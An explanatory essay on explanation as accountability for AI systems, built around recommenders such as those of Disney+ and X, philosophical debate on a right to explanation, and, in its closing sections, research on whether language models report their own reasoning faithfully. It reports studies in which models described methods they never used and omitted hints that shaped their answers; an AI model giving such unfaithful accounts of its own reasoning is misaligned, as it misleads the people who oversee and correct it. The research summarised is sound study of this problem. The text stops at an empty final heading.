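# Explanation as a form of accountability for AI systems, from errors to recommendations

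## What a recommender does and what counts as an explanation

Software now makes or shapes many decisions about people, from whether a bank grants a loan to which film a streaming service puts at the top of the screen, and those people often want to know why. On one view, a system's operator, the organisation that runs it and is responsible for its use, is accountable only if it can give reasons. Accountability here means a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Applying this view requires knowing what counts as an explanation and whether the system provides the information needed to give one. Recommenders, which score items for a user and show the highest-ranked ones, are a convenient first example because most internet users encounter several a day.

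### From history to ranked list

A recommender takes as input the interaction history, the record of what a user has watched, bought, liked or skipped. It then usually works in three stages, which Google's course page *Recommendation systems overview* calls candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate generation narrows the catalogue, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the remaining items and selects about ten. Re-ranking adjusts that short list by further rules, such as removing items the user has explicitly disliked or moving newer items up. Operators also pursue commercial aims at this stage. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists monetization alongside diversity and fairness among the objectives of re-ranking.

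*DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that orders films and series on the Disney+ homepage, which follows this plan. For each title in a recent stretch of a profile's history, the model receives a numerical summary of the synopsis, genre and cast, along with the device, time and length of the viewing. It condenses these into one list of numbers for the profile, combines that list with similar numbers for a candidate title, and outputs a score for whether the viewer will engage with the title and an estimate of how long. It does this for thousands of candidates per request, with a median delay of 50 milliseconds or less.

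Outsiders can follow some of the same steps on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version released in September 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from other accounts. For each post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as that the viewer will like, reply to or repost it, and a weighted sum of these is the base score. Multipliers then adjust that score. Under the default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. Finally, the system inserts advertisements and other modules at fixed positions. An item's place on the screen may therefore depend more on a multiplier or an advertising slot than on anything the viewer did.

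Some newer systems merge the stages. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a move towards single generative models that both retrieve and rank, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which a language model of the kind behind chatbots writes the recommendations itself. X rewrote its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets*, the new version replaces hand-made features with a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use.

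### Why nobody can read the reasons off the model

Recommenders are hard to explain even when they are small. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) studies one of the simplest learned recommenders, which represents each user by 20 numbers and each film by another 20. It scores a film for a user by taking the dot product, which means multiplying each of the user's numbers by the film's number in the same position and adding the 20 results. Training adjusts the numbers until films that people chose score higher than films sampled from those they did not choose.

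Anyone could do that sum on paper in a few minutes without learning why the item was recommended. No designer decided what the seventh number stands for, so knowing that the seventh product in the sum is the largest doesn't help the user.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, and a 20-number score has only the first. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters (the learned numbers) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.

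A person can do neither with deployed models. DRanker has about 7 million parameters, and reading them aloud at one a second, day and night, would take 81 days. Some other rankers are much larger. *RankUp* (2026) reports that the advertising rankers in Tencent's messaging app Weixin grew from about 10 million parameters to 100 million, and *RankMixer* (2025) describes an industrial ranker that grew from 16 million to 1 billion.

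Researchers have made some progress in naming what the numbers encode. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) notes that it is not straightforward to identify why a recommender picks a specific item for a particular user. It uses a second neural network to rewrite each user's numbers as a short list of active patterns, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". When tested on invented users with 75 known patterns, the method recovered most of the patterns. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) applied a related technique to a film recommender. For some units, the 50 films that activated them most strongly were all comedies, all horror or all science fiction. The match was weaker for other genres, at 60 per cent for the best action unit and 52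 per cent for the best crime unit.

This is progress, but labeling a unit "comedy" doesn't explain a recommendation. Someone still has to show that the unit affected this score for this user.

### A recommender small enough to check

The distinctions are easier to see in an invented recommender whose scoring rule is fully known. A user has watched four films: A and B, both about space; C, a romance; and D, a cartoon. The service scores a fifth film, Y, as a possible recommendation. Y's score starts at 0.20 and gains 0.40 if the user has watched A, B or both. Watching C adds 0.10, and watching D adds nothing.

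score of Y = 0.20 + 0.40 (if A or B or both) + 0.10 (if C)

For this user the score is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.70. The service shows Y if the score exceeds 0.50, so Y appears. Every possible history falls into one of four cases:

| A or B in the history? | C in the history? | Score of Y | Does Y appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.20 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |

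The 0.50 cut-off stands in for the rules at the end of a real system, and the example has no gathering step because there is only one candidate. The score of 0.70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the user will watch Y. Khokher and colleagues make the same point about DRanker, whose engagement score is meant to order titles, not to forecast how often viewers pick them. The overlap between A and B is deliberate. Either space film earns the full 0.40 and the other then adds nothing, so it is hard to divide the credit between them.

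### One output or the whole system

The table above describes the whole system, while "Y appeared because your history contains films about space" explains one output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compares describing a system to explaining how to bake a cake without referring to any specific cake. It defines an explanation of a decision as an account that a person can understand of how particular inputs led to a particular output, which is the sense that matters for accountability.

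"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" says that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently or two different ones the same. Attribution methods address the first by giving each input a number for its contribution. Counterfactual explanations address the second by stating a change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

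A description of a whole system can be very long and still leave every output unexplained. X's code release runs to roughly 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the code calls the ranking model as an outside service and that all 30 ranking weights default to zero, with the working values held elsewhere. A reader of the code can learn that the system predicts likes and replies, but not which of them it rewards or why a particular post reached a particular viewer.

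A justification is an account of why a decision was right, not of what caused it. "People who finish Y tend to rate it highly" might justify showing Y, but it played no part in producing the 0.70. Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also mix them, writing of "reasons or justifications" just before they settle on a definition of explanation that concerns only the process.

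### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Explanation facilities go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned from hand-written if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, asked the doctor questions. If the doctor typed WHY, it printed the rule it was working on, so the explanation was part of the program itself. The invented recommender's formula is also its explanation, and some learned models can work this way if their makers keep them small. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect a whole tree and calculate its output.

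Explanations of models with millions of parameters are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the output. Such an explanation might be a list of films that influenced the recommendation or a sentence from a language model. Lipton points out that this approach lets an operator keep an opaque model without losing predictive performance.

The line between the two approaches is not sharp. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently readable, because a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, which a transformer uses to weigh parts of its input against each other. Some researchers took attention weights to be a built-in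 explanation until later work cast doubt on this. DRanker also uses attention, so it is tempting to read its weights as reasons.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose the service displays "Because you watched D" beside film Y. This explanation is plausible, since a user who remembers enjoying the cartoon may find it convincing, but it is unfaithful because D contributed nothing to the score.

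Conversely, a faithful explanation can sound implausible. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. "Her risk is lower because she has asthma" would be a faithful explanation, but it would sound absurd to a doctor. The model had learned this pattern from data in which asthma patients died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. The explanation was valuable despite sounding implausible, because a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

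Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. The judge could not tell from the wording that the explanation was unfaithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness that do not rely on human opinion of the explanation. People's explanations of their own choices may be unfaithful too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly switched.

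### Who asks

The end user, who sees the recommendation, mostly wants a short explanation of why the system recommended this film, whether it is worth two hours, and perhaps how to get fewer like it. One line naming the space films would be enough.

An affected person is someone a system makes a decision about, whether or not they use the system. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what can still be done about it. Recommenders also have affected persons, such as the author of a reply on X, who has a stake in the multiplier that cuts the reply's score to 0.5625 but never sees the calculation.

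Operators look for faults, which are usually patterns across many outputs, so an explanation of one recommendation helps them mainly as a clue. While building DRanker, Disney's engineers tried a design that recommended children's programmes to everybody in the morning, regardless of what they had watched. They now test each new version on invented viewer profiles and block its release if it fails.

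Regulators care about the system as a whole and its effects on the public. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their recommenders create. Bekavac and Mayer list what an outside examiner would need to assess those risks on X, including the values of the ranking weights in use and a measure of how much a paid blue checkmark raises a post's score.

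A court deciding a particular dispute typically wants to know whether a certain input, such as an applicant's race, affected a certain decision, and how much. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in many American civil cases the person complaining must first present evidence of an error. Only then must the other side give an innocent explanation or concede the mistake.

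## Accountability as a duty to answer for decisions

Courts are one of several kinds of bodies that can make an organisation answer for its actions. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls any such body a forum and the party that answers to it the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition fits a company that runs a recommender system just as well as the European Union institutions Bovens had in mind.

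A press release does not meet this definition, because nobody gets to question it. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are sufficient without any threat of consequences, but Bovens argues that the actor would then only be providing information. On Bovens's view, a lender that gives a rejected applicant an excellent explanation but can ignore her reply without consequences is not accountable to her.

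The actor has to justify its conduct as well as explain it. For film Y in the invented recommender, the explanation is that the user's space films added 0.40 to the score. The operator would still have to defend its choice to score films this way.

It can be hard to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A feed has the same problem when separate teams build the model, set the multipliers and sell the advertising slots. Courts often avoid the problem by holding the organisation accountable and leaving it to assign individual blame. For AI systems, that makes the operator the obvious actor, since a model cannot be fined or dismissed.

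### Transparency, liability and moral responsibility

People often use "accountability" for several neighbouring ideas, each of which can occur without the others.

A streaming service that publishes its whole scoring formula but declines to discuss it offers only transparency. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability because it can give a forum information, but openness doesn't guarantee that any forum will examine that information.

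Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm. A manufacturer may have to pay for a kitchen fire caused by a faulty toaster even if no reasonable test would have found the fault. The manufacturer then pays without disclosing or defending its conduct, and without having done anything blameworthy.

A person can be morally responsible for a decision that nobody else knows about. An engineer might knowingly release a change that shows upsetting videos to grieving people, break no law and never tell anyone. She deserves blame, but no forum knows there is anything to ask her about.

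The head of a security agency might defend a lawful and sensible decision before a closed parliamentary committee that can cut the agency's budget. The head is accountable to the committee even though the public doesn't hear the explanation and the head is neither liable nor to blame.

The "not interested" button on many feeds can also be mistaken for accountability. It gives users some influence over what they see next, which Bovens would call responsiveness, but it doesn't require anyone to defend what the feed has already shown them.

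### When people can demand an explanation

Bovens's definition does not specify which decisions an actor has to explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues start from the fact that explanations take time and effort. Hospitals make newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but they don't ask this of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more. The researchers use examples like this, along with American law, to derive three conditions under which society expects an explanation.

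People have a duty to answer for a decision only if it affects someone else. Investors who lose their own money don't have to explain their strategy to anyone, but if they lose a client's money, the client may be entitled to an explanation.

Knowing that the decision was wrong must also have some value, usually because someone could receive compensation or later decisions could improve. A casino cannot demand that a winning roulette player explain the bet, since it has no remedy and would learn nothing useful.

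Lastly, there must be a reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon or a lender never checks a credit report. The outcome may be strange, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. Or the decision-maker may have the power and the incentive to benefit at other people's expense, which is why company directors have to explain some decisions that look proper.

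These conditions can be met to different degrees. If an injury is serious and a court could easily remedy it, less evidence of a mistake is needed to justify asking for an explanation. Strong evidence of a mistake can justify asking even when the harm is minor.

The three questions described earlier, which an explanation can answer, help check for different problems. Asking for the main factors is useful when some factors are compulsory or forbidden; a custody ruling, for example, must consider the child's interests. Asking whether one change would have reversed the decision is useful when information has both proper and improper uses. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. In the film example, Y was recommended mainly because of the space films. Removing the romance would not have changed the recommendation, but removing both space films would have. A user who had watched only A, a space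 film, would be recommended Y, while a user who had watched only C, the romance, would not, because either space film alone adds the full 0.40 and the romance adds only 0.10.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, for now, AI systems should provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a person. Organisations then couldn't use software to avoid explaining their decisions, and manufacturers wouldn't have to build explanations into devices like toasters. The proposal is modest, and it would keep the quirks of existing law. American judges must explain criminal sentences, for example, but juries don't have to explain their verdicts. The three conditions describe when people demand explanations, which is some evidence, but not proof, of when they should.

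### The argument by premises

The claim that operators must give reasons for what their systems decide rests on four premises:

1. Those whose decisions affect others must answer for them.
2. Answering for a decision requires reasons for that particular decision.
3. The reasons must be the ones that actually operated.
4. Available methods can supply them.

The first premise is far too broad. The three conditions exclude trivial and private decisions, but they don't exclude jury verdicts, which can send someone to prison and which juries don't have to explain. One justification for this exemption is that public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that the law restrains jurors in another way, by making them deliberate with each other. A model that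 ranks thousands of films in 50 milliseconds has no such deliberation, so an operator that wanted a similar exemption would need to show a comparable restraint.

The second premise is easier to challenge, because people can impose consequences or check a system without asking for reasons. Under strict liability in the United States, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer made its design decisions. Statistics can show that a lender approves men more often than otherwise similar women, and some discrimination is visible only in aggregate. Occasionally a mathematical guarantee is enough. For example, people accept that a lottery is fair because it follows a fixed process, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular ticket lost.

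Each of these substitutes has a gap. Under strict liability, the injured person receives compensation whether or not anyone acted wrongly, so in Bovens's terms it replaces accountability rather than providing it. Statistics cannot show whether the lender refused a particular woman because of her sex. Guarantees require an exact specification of the task, which no one can give for "recommend a good film". Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore think explanation is most useful where the goals are incompletely specified and the inputs might be wrong.

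*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) provides a harder case for the second premise. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without an explanation of their own case. The general rule was enough because it was short and people knew their own incomes. A ranking model with millions of parameters has no such rule to publish, so the second premise is more plausible there.

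Vredenburgh also doubts the third premise, that accountability usually requires the reasons that actually produced a decision. Institutions often defend their decisions by citing a rule and the case for it, even when the rule only approximately describes what staff do. That is enough if the forum wants to judge the policy, but not if it suspects that staff depart from it. An employer with a respectable hiring rule may still have rejected someone because of her race. False reasons also mislead people who act on them. If the streaming service falsely says that it recommended film Y because of the cartoon, a user who deletes the cartoon from her history will still see Y.

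In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) raises a different difficulty, that software may not have reasons at all. Suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles videos the viewer has watched. The viewer may still want to know why similarity counts. Perhaps people tend to like similar videos, or perhaps people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to binge. The second answer is more troubling, and the viewer wouldn't learn it from being told that the video is similar to ones they watched. Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. The system may reflect the reasons of the company that runs it, but Taylor notes that companies often keep those secret. That is a serious practical obstacle, though a forum with sufficient powers could order the company to disclose them.

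The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and researchers disagree about it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are optimistic because an examiner can test whether race affected a loan decision by running the system again with only the applicant's race changed, which doesn't require inspecting the model's internals or revealing trade secrets. However, the operator must have stored the data, and the relevant terms must be known in advance. For example, nobody can identify proxies for age if the data never recorded age. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-offs of opaque systems directly. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say that most explanation methods produce a clue that an expert must investigate. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since an experiment can often settle whether a specified input changed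 an output but falls far short of fully explaining why.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) proposes that people make the decisions, with AI in a supporting role, so that they can explain those decisions without referring to the model. This could work for a doctor or a loan officer, but not for a recommendation feed, where no person chooses the individual items.

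### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules and get mistakes corrected. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to evaluate teachers. Those who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, so they could neither dispute their scores nor learn how to do better.

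Vredenburgh holds that an interest grounds a right only if the interest is weighty, the right protects it better than the alternatives do, and the burden is tolerable. The proposed right to explanation therefore applies only to powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and not where little is at stake. Decision-makers would only have to describe their rules at a high level, say why those rules are appropriate, and tell people what generally leads to a better result. Experts, similar to the caseworkers who help people with welfare claims, would help them use this information free of charge.

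Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough. Several employers rejected Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill jobs after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Without such help, most applicants would not have known what to do with that score, because they wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was a good measure.

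Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but sees three obstacles to a right to them. Complex systems may not reveal which factors made a difference, it may be incoherent to ask such systems for reasons, and the right would expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor would instead judge automated decisions by their outcomes, so that a system that consistently favours the rich would justify a response, whatever the reason. Vredenburgh has a fair reply to the objection about scrutiny, which is that employment and credit law already impose similar duties at a bearable cost. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect an individual's autonomy. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency,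 and that no improvement in average outcomes would show that respect.

An outcomes test also has to measure more than the model's accuracy. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by an AI that was 86 per cent accurate were right 53.9 per cent of the time, largely because they kept their own answers when the AI disagreed. This counts against the view that an accurate model is sufficient, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped.

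Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right more broadly in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that its most plausible versions are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who never receive an explanation may never discover that they had a complaint. Behm found out only because a friend told him.

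Other philosophers think the right, or something like it, needs a different foundation. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases it on trust. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right, because requiring explanations that people can rely on and check makes open-ended decisions less accurate. They would require detailed explanations where legality, fairness or trust calls for them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify whole systems to the public, because telling individuals how to get a better result leaves them dependent on rules they cannot challenge. That seems right for judging a policy, but someone like Behm would still need to know what happened in his own case.

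### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated systems face an unrealistically high standard because critics overestimate how transparent people are. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found some evidence of a double standard in three experiments, where people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They also write that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they decide, which is too sweeping. Judges in the United States must explain criminal sentences, and Vredenburgh cites a British law that requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal on request.

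Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent because opaque AI is already at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The conclusion is doubtful even if the premise is true. If doctors and models are equally opaque, perhaps both should explain more. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations. Scale is one plausible reason, since a biased model can repeat the same error across a country, far beyond the one branch that a biased loan officer affects.

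Holding doctors and AI systems to the same standard of explanation would still require different work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can usually give reasons months later if a patient sues, though the account may be inaccurate. An AI system can provide an explanation later only if its designers arranged to keep the necessary records. However, an operator can rerun a stored decision exactly, which no one can do with a doctor.

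Wasserman Rozen and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the differences between people and machines. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to support a fair procedure in which people can challenge it, to respect the agency of both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to write down reasons makes a judge slow down and worry about what colleagues will think, but it doesn't have this effect on a model. A model's explanations are often too technical or unreliable to support a challenge, and it is unclear whether a machine can show respect for anyone. Its explanations can serve only the fourth purpose, and this is a risk because language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers, which could increase people's trust in a system that doesn't deserve it.

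This is a good argument against relying on automatic messages to end users, but a weaker one against imposing a duty on operators, whose managers do worry about courts and reputations. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence the people who design and deploy a model, but they suspect, without measuring it, that the effect is small.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a streaming service recommends a dull film to a viewer. The recommendation affects someone other than the operator and may waste two hours of her time, but she can stop watching, and an inquiry would achieve little. She also has little reason to suspect an error, since any system that predicts taste will often be wrong. The operator owes her no explanation, although it may offer one to win her trust. If the service kept promoting dull films that it had produced itself, she would at least have grounds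 for suspicion.

A teenager whose feed keeps showing her weight-loss videos is a much more serious case. Her health may suffer, and knowing the cause would be valuable because the operator could change the feed. But if the operator built the feed to maximise viewing time and she keeps watching, the system is working as designed, and there may be no faulty input or surprising output. The company is open to suspicion because it profits from attention that may be harming her, and this affects what it should have to explain. "Because you watched similar videos" might be true, but she, her parents or a regulator would also need to know why the company rewards viewing time in such cases and whether it checked the effects on teenagers. Test accounts might reveal the pattern better than an explanation of any single video.

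A seller who drops from the first page of an online marketplace to the fifth may lose much of her income, and the marketplace could restore her position if it had made a mistake. The drop alone is not evidence of a mistake, because one seller can rise only if another falls. She also can't see how the marketplace scored her competitors. If she must give grounds for suspicion before she can demand an explanation, she may need the explanation to find those grounds. American law eases this problem in some discrimination cases by letting plaintiffs use statistics to shift the burden to the decision-maker, but a single seller has no such statistics. One of Vredenburgh's free experts could gather complaints from many sellers and look for a pattern. If the marketplace also sells competing products of its own, the seller already has a reason to ask for an explanation.

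## Giving reasons after an error

After an error, the person affected usually wants to know what happened, why it was wrong, what caused it, who could have prevented it, and what the operator will now do for her and for others in the same position. A bank that wrongly refuses her a loan and then writes "your score was below our minimum" may have explained the output truthfully, but it has told her almost none of this.

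### Cause, justification, excuse and apology

Suppose the streaming service recommends film Y to a woman who is watching with her six-year-old, and the film turns out to be frightening. The service could give a cause: "Y appeared because your history contains space films." It could offer a justification, denying that anything went wrong: "Y was a sensible choice, because most people who like space films enjoy it." It could make an excuse, conceding that the recommendation was bad but putting the blame elsewhere: "The distributor told us that Y was suitable for children." Or it could make an apology, accepting the blame and normally promising to act differently: "We should have checked the rating, we are sorry, and we now check every one."

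The operator can name a cause alongside any of the other replies, but it can't coherently justify a decision and also apologise for it, because apologising means admitting the decision was wrong. A cause such as a software fault explains the error, but the operator chose to release the software, so the fault is an excuse only if reasonable testing would have missed it. An apology that names no cause is hard to evaluate, because the woman can't tell whether the promised change would have spared her child the film.

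### Where the fault lies

Quite different faults can produce the same bad recommendation. In the invented recommender, Y scored 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.70 and passed the cut-off of 0.50. In this example, the user then complains.

The data may have been wrong. Suppose her brother watched the space films A and B on her account, and her own history contains only C and D. Then her score should have been 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and Y should not have appeared. In that case the operator owes her an explanation of the cause and a correction, which has to delete both of her brother's films because either one alone would keep the score at 0.70. The operator may also have an excuse, since it can't tell who is watching, but the excuse is weaker if it sells family subscriptions without separate profiles.

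She may instead have watched all four films herself, and the inference was wrong. Perhaps space films predict a liking for Y much less well than the rule assumes, and the bonus for them should have been 0.15. Her score would then have been 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, just under the cut-off. Correcting her history would not help. The rule has also been wrong about other people who watched A or B, so the operator should change it and find out how many of them it affected.

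Sometimes the data and the prediction are both right, and the fault lies in the objective. The service predicted that she would watch Y, and she watched it to the end but regretted the evening. The operator had rewarded watching time when it should have been trying to benefit her. Debugging will not reveal this fault. Whoever chose the objective has to defend it or admit that it was a poor choice. The teenager whose feed fills with weight-loss videos may be the victim of a much more serious fault of this kind.

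Finally, the operator may have known that such errors would happen and accepted the risk. With a cut-off of 0.50, the service shows Y to users who score 0.60 as well as to those who score 0.70. A cut-off of 0.65 would exclude the first group and prevent some bad recommendations, but it would also withhold Y from people who would have enjoyed it. An operator that chose the lower cut-off deliberately can't say that it didn't expect the errors. It should give the justification it had at the time, including how many errors it expected, who would suffer from them and which safer options it rejected. A film service can do this in a sentence, but a lender should be able to produce a document. If the only justification the lender can find was written after the complaint, there is reason to doubt that anyone weighed the risk.

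Operators have an incentive to blame an error on the data, because a data fault may affect only one customer and doesn't implicate anyone's design. So it matters who diagnoses the error and what evidence they have.

### What people and models know about their own decisions

The quickest way to get an account of an error is to ask the system that made it. Chatbots answer immediately, as do agents, which are language models that can run commands as well as write text. But the system's account can replace the operator's only if the system has access to what caused its behaviour, reports those causes truthfully, and then behaves as its report implies.

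In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice, much as an observer would.

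Other psychologists disputed this. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the argument between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised the subject had become. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but no empirical programme was continuing its work. Still, the evidence is good enough that an investigator shouldn't treat an employee's sincere account of a mistake as an exact record of what went on in her head.

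Language models can have the same problem, and researchers can sometimes check for it by looking inside them. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it. The false description did no harm because the answer was correct, but if the answer had been wrong, someone using the description to find the error would have checked steps the model never performed.

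Most tests don't require looking inside the model. The experimenter adds a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the hint is known to have caused the change, and an honest explanation of the answer should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models often left out hints they had used, and acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

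Training can improve this considerably. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, whether its answer would change if the hint were removed, and to what. Before training, it got both parts right 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the experimenters had chosen questions so that about half the answers would change. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 83.4 per cent of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training to predict Qwen's behaviour, reached only 58.1 per cent. The gap suggests that Qwen was using information about itself that another model couldn't easily learn.

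Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so it may explain a version that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training models on explanations of their earlier behaviour, then examining cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. Their models' explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of these cases for questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

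Some evidence suggests that the models weren't merely guessing well. When Guo and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its answers and explanations tended to shift together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without that restraint. The ability also extended to new material. A model that had learned arbitrary answers to nonsense questions could explain how a hint affected those answers 90.5 per cent of the time, though nobody had trained it to explain them.

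These results are impressive, but each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue. After a real error, the investigator typically doesn't know which input to ask about. General self-knowledge looked much weaker in 2025. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment by Lindsey, who planted representations of known concepts inside models and asked them about their own states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions.

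Even a correct answer can mislead about the cause of an error. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a model that moved around a grid of walls, doors and keys. In three cases it walked into a wall, and each time it correctly answered, when questioned separately, that the way was blocked. These answers came from a fresh run of the model, which may have worked out something that the original decision never used. They therefore do not establish that the original run had identified the wall and moved into it anyway. A single reply can also be unreliable. When the model was asked whether there was a key in a neighbouring cell, a single reply was right 67.4 per cent of the time, while the most common of ten replies was right 97.0 per cent.

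### Whether the account is true

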